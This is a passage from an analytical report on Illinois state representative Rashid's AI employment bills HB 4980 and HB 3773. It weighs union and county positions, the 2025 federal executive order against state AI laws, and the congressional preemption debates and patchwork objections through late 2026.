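AFSCME may have helped write HB 4980. An undated article, AFSCME Council 31's *AFSCME puts AI on the legislative agenda*, reports that the union developed a bill to ensure that its "members' work can't be replaced by AI" and that people keep strict control over AI's output. The article does not give a bill number, but the description fits HB 4980 well, and the union's involvement would explain the bill's sweeping protection against automation. The article also quotes Dave Beck, a regional director of the union who had served on the state task force that Rashid co-chaired.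 The unions' support shows that organized public workers want the bill. It is weaker evidence that the bill is well designed, because their members would benefit directly from its limits on automation.

The Illinois State Association of Counties opposes HB 4980. In its staff analysis, *Human Control of AI Act* (2026), it accepts that the bill would make government more accountable but objects to the burden on counties.

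The association's best-supported objections are cost and expertise. It argues that many small and mid-sized counties may have nobody who can assess an algorithm, and that the work would recur every two years. The bill does require these repeated assessments, with no exemption for small counties and no funding. A county could avoid the expense by not using such systems, but it would lose whatever time or money they saved.

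The association also expects delays in public benefits, because employees would have to verify decisions that software now makes in seconds. It describes the requirement as a check on decisions to deny, reduce or end benefits, but the bill requires human review of any function related to running a public assistance program, which would seem to include approvals. Delay is therefore a stronger objection than the association suggests. But nothing in the bill supports its claim that employees would have to give residents a clear written explanation.

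The analysis also warns that people harmed by a system could sue counties for damages and attorney's fees. The risk is real, particularly because the bill lets workers sue on behalf of others in the same position and sets no threshold for inaccuracy. But only employees, job candidates and unions could sue under the bill, so a resident who lost benefits could not.

The association doesn't mention the ban on transferring employees' duties to software, which could cost counties more than the audits. It also assumes that a county could still use software to screen job applicants after negotiating with the union, although the bill may forbid such screening entirely.

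HB 4980 attracted more support than most of Rashid's earlier AI bills. It has 22 co-sponsors, including Andrade, who filed HB 3773, and the Labor and Commerce Committee approved it 18–9, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4980* (2026). The full House did not vote on it that spring. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on April 17, 2026, and no later action is evident. It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

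## Why does he say states must act without waiting for Congress?

Rashid argues that AI is harming people now, that Congress has not dealt with it, and that Illinois has the authority to step in. His argument also depends on whether a state's rules do more good than national rules would do later, a question he seldom discusses.

In 2023, Rashid cited a "regulatory gap" to explain why states were taking "preliminary steps" on AI, according to Illinois House Democrats. In February 2024, he rejected a "wait and see approach" and urged Illinois legislators to "keep pace" with the technology, Illinois House Democrats reported. These early statements did not criticize Congress, and the 2024 one did not mention hiring.

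Rashid added discrimination to his argument on December 12, 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In a statement released by Illinois House Democrats (2025), he accused Trump of "trampling on our Constitutional separation of powers". He said AI can cause harm through "privacy invasions, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, and job losses", and that Illinois would "not be cowed into submission". He gave no examples of discrimination and did not mention HB 3773, the state's law on AI in employment, which was to take effect 20 days later.

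There is good evidence that software can discriminate, but nobody has shown how often it does so in Illinois. That gap matters more for audits, which every employer covered by the rule must pay for, than for a ban on discrimination, which costs little to an employer whose software is fair.

### What the executive order does

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. This one, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set several of them to work against state AI laws:

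- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose some of the remaining money from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enact or enforce such laws.
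- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

None of this cancels a state law. To do that, federal officials need a statute from Congress, a regulation based on one, or a court ruling. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point, writing that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" but that Congress could. Miller (2025) reported his comment and Rashid's in *Illinois legislator vows that state ‘won't be bullied’ by Trump executive order*. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, the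 lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the order to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, suggested that the federal government's power to regulate interstate commerce could let it override state laws. But the Constitution gives that power to Congress, so his argument supports a statute better than an executive order. According to Miller, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's pork rules even though they affected farmers in other states. HB 3773 looks even safer than those rules because it deals with how employers treat their own workers.

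Rashid was partly right about the separation of powers. The term normally refers to the division of power among Congress, the president and the courts, while the division between the federal government and the states is called federalism. His accusation fits the funding threats best, because Congress decides how to spend federal money. Rep. Dan Didech, a fellow Illinois Democrat, was more precise when he objected to the withholding of "statutorily guaranteed federal funds".

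Rashid also said the order "effectively deregulates" AI. This was too strong, because state laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. But a state that feared losing money might abandon a law before any judge ruled on it.

The order also conflicts with Rashid's view of discrimination. In it, Trump argued that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. HB 3773 also has a rule about effects. In the invented example of the race-blind program, the applicants are equally qualified, so correcting the scores would not misrepresent who can do the job. Trump's objection is stronger when a program measures a skill that the job requires and the groups differ in that skill. HB 3773 mentions no defense for that case.

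HB 4980, Rashid's bill on AI in public employment, might fare better than HB 3773. The order bars the advisers' draft law from preempting state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI", an exception that could cover much of HB 4980. The exception does not protect rules for private employers, bind Congress or restrict the Litigation Task Force.

### His part in the campaign against preemption

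In the December statement, Rashid said he had been "part of bipartisan efforts urging Congress not to preempt state regulation of AI" and added, "We have been successful." In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It would have stopped Illinois from enforcing HB 3773, which had not yet taken effect, unless one of the moratorium's exemptions applied. According to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, 260 state lawmakers signed a letter against the moratorium, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. The Senate rejected it 99–1.

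In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. More than 290 state lawmakers objected (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). So did a group of members of Congress, in a letter published by Matsui (2025) that also opposed the executive order Trump was then considering. Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, joined other attorneys general in asking Congress for federal protections instead of a ban on state laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office.

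Rashid may have signed either of the two earlier letters from state lawmakers, but this is unconfirmed. His name appears on a letter of June 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that also publicized the earlier two. According to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), the signatories came from 42 states and were led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. The letter shows that Rashid joined a bipartisan effort, but it came six months after he had claimed to be part of one.

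He was right that the campaign had succeeded so far, but his explanation, that AI's potential for harm is "undeniable", is more doubtful. A legislator could oppose preemption just to protect state power, and the moratorium also faced a Senate rule that limits what a budget bill can contain.

The 2026 letter opposed the draft Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released in the U.S. House on June 4. The draft would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

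Rashid and the other signatories warned that the draft would override laws against developing AI "in a way that discriminates against workers or homebuyers". HB 3773 would probably have survived, because it regulates employers that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Rashid's failed 2024 bill HB 5322, which would have made developers assess their tools for discrimination, would have been more likely to be overridden. The signatories also feared that technology companies would use the provision in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

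By signing this letter, Rashid committed himself to more than his separation-of-powers complaint, which would not apply to a law passed by Congress. It is still unclear whether he would accept preemption in return for strong federal rules. The signatories offered to work on "thoughtful national policy" without saying what it should contain. Colorado's attorney general was more specific, writing in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that preemption would be appropriate if the federal law were robust and state attorneys general could enforce it. Didech, too, thinks many aspects of AI regulation belong at the federal level.

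### The objection to a patchwork

The main argument for waiting is that different rules in each state raise costs, especially for small companies. Suppose a software company sells in 20 states and spends $20,000 checking each state's AI law. The total of $400,000 would be 40% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 million a year, but 0.04% for one that takes in $1 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why the objection often comes from people who speak for startups.

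Trump made this argument in the executive order, warning of "50 different regulatory regimes", though he gave no estimate of the cost. In a letter published by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, a coalition called for temporary preemption to help startups compete and attract investment. The coalition stressed that existing laws would still apply while Congress worked on a national framework. This is a fair point about discrimination, which was illegal before AI laws existed. Waiting would deprive workers of the additional protections, such as notice that an employer is using AI.

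Illinois legislators heard the objection in the spring of 2026, though mostly about other subjects. The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* covers testimony on four House bills:

- HB 4705, on public safety and child protection (Rashid's 2024 bill with the same number was unrelated)
- HB 5756, on companies that use algorithms to set prices
- HB 4557, on political deepfakes
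- HB 5044, on liability for harm caused by chatbots

Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network opposed HB 5044, arguing that state-by-state standards could hurt startups and favor big technology companies. Didech replied that every carmaker has to install seat belts, whatever its size. Kahn then agreed that core safety rules were important but said that broad liability would fall hardest on small firms. A federal law with equally broad liability would cause the same problem, so the dispute was no longer really about state-by-state standards. Kahn had some reason to worry, because the bill as introduced did not define harm.

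The Senate held nearly 11 hours of hearings on dozens of AI bills, then produced a package of eight covering large AI developers, chatbots, ticket sales, consumer data, rents and schools. SB 340, which would ban selling personal data to influence decisions such as job screening, was the closest to Rashid's concerns. Industry advocates warned in committee of a "patchwork environment" and urged legislators to wait for federal action, according to *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026). No reported testimony from either chamber was about HB 3773 or HB 4980.

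Senator Bill Cunningham, who led the Senate package, answered that "not much is happening at all in Washington". He also argued that states could avoid a patchwork by copying one another's laws. Illinois had modeled its bills on laws in California and New York to create a "de facto national standard", and he estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the country's AI market.

This is a good reply where states copy one another, but Illinois also wanted to go further. Didech promoted HB 4705 as breaking "new ground" on chatbots, whistleblowers and independent audits. SB 315, the Senate's bill on large developers, became law in July. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of those developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that already complied with the other two states' laws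 would still have more to do in Illinois. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, nevertheless supported both bills, so the industry is not united against state regulation.

The objection that state laws create a patchwork is weaker against a ban on discrimination than against rules on paperwork. An employer can use the same fair hiring program in every state, but a company that hires in ten states may need ten versions of a notice, or one long version that satisfies the strictest state. Illinois has no final notice rules, which makes this harder.

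Colorado's experience also supports the patchwork objection. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had already repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination when the Trump administration singled it out in a new proposal in July 2026. Companies that had prepared for the law may have wasted their money. Rashid has not publicly answered the objection in any detail. In his December statement, he treats the order as a favor to "Big Tech", which does not address the costs to small companies.

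### Where federal preemption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws or a comprehensive AI law of its own. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Rashid's claim that Congress has failed to act has therefore held up in the almost four years since he filed his first AI bill.

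States were still increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the executive order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But in August 2026 the Justice Department filed a court statement supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, still maintained in late November that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

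There is no sign of a federal lawsuit against HB 3773, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has classed it as onerous. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) predicts that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Rashid would then have to decide how much state authority to give up in exchange for one.

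In 2026, Illinois legislators also proposed adding disparate impact to the Human Rights Act through SB 3777 and HB 5386. The outcome of the bills is unconfirmed, and Rashid has no known public position on them.
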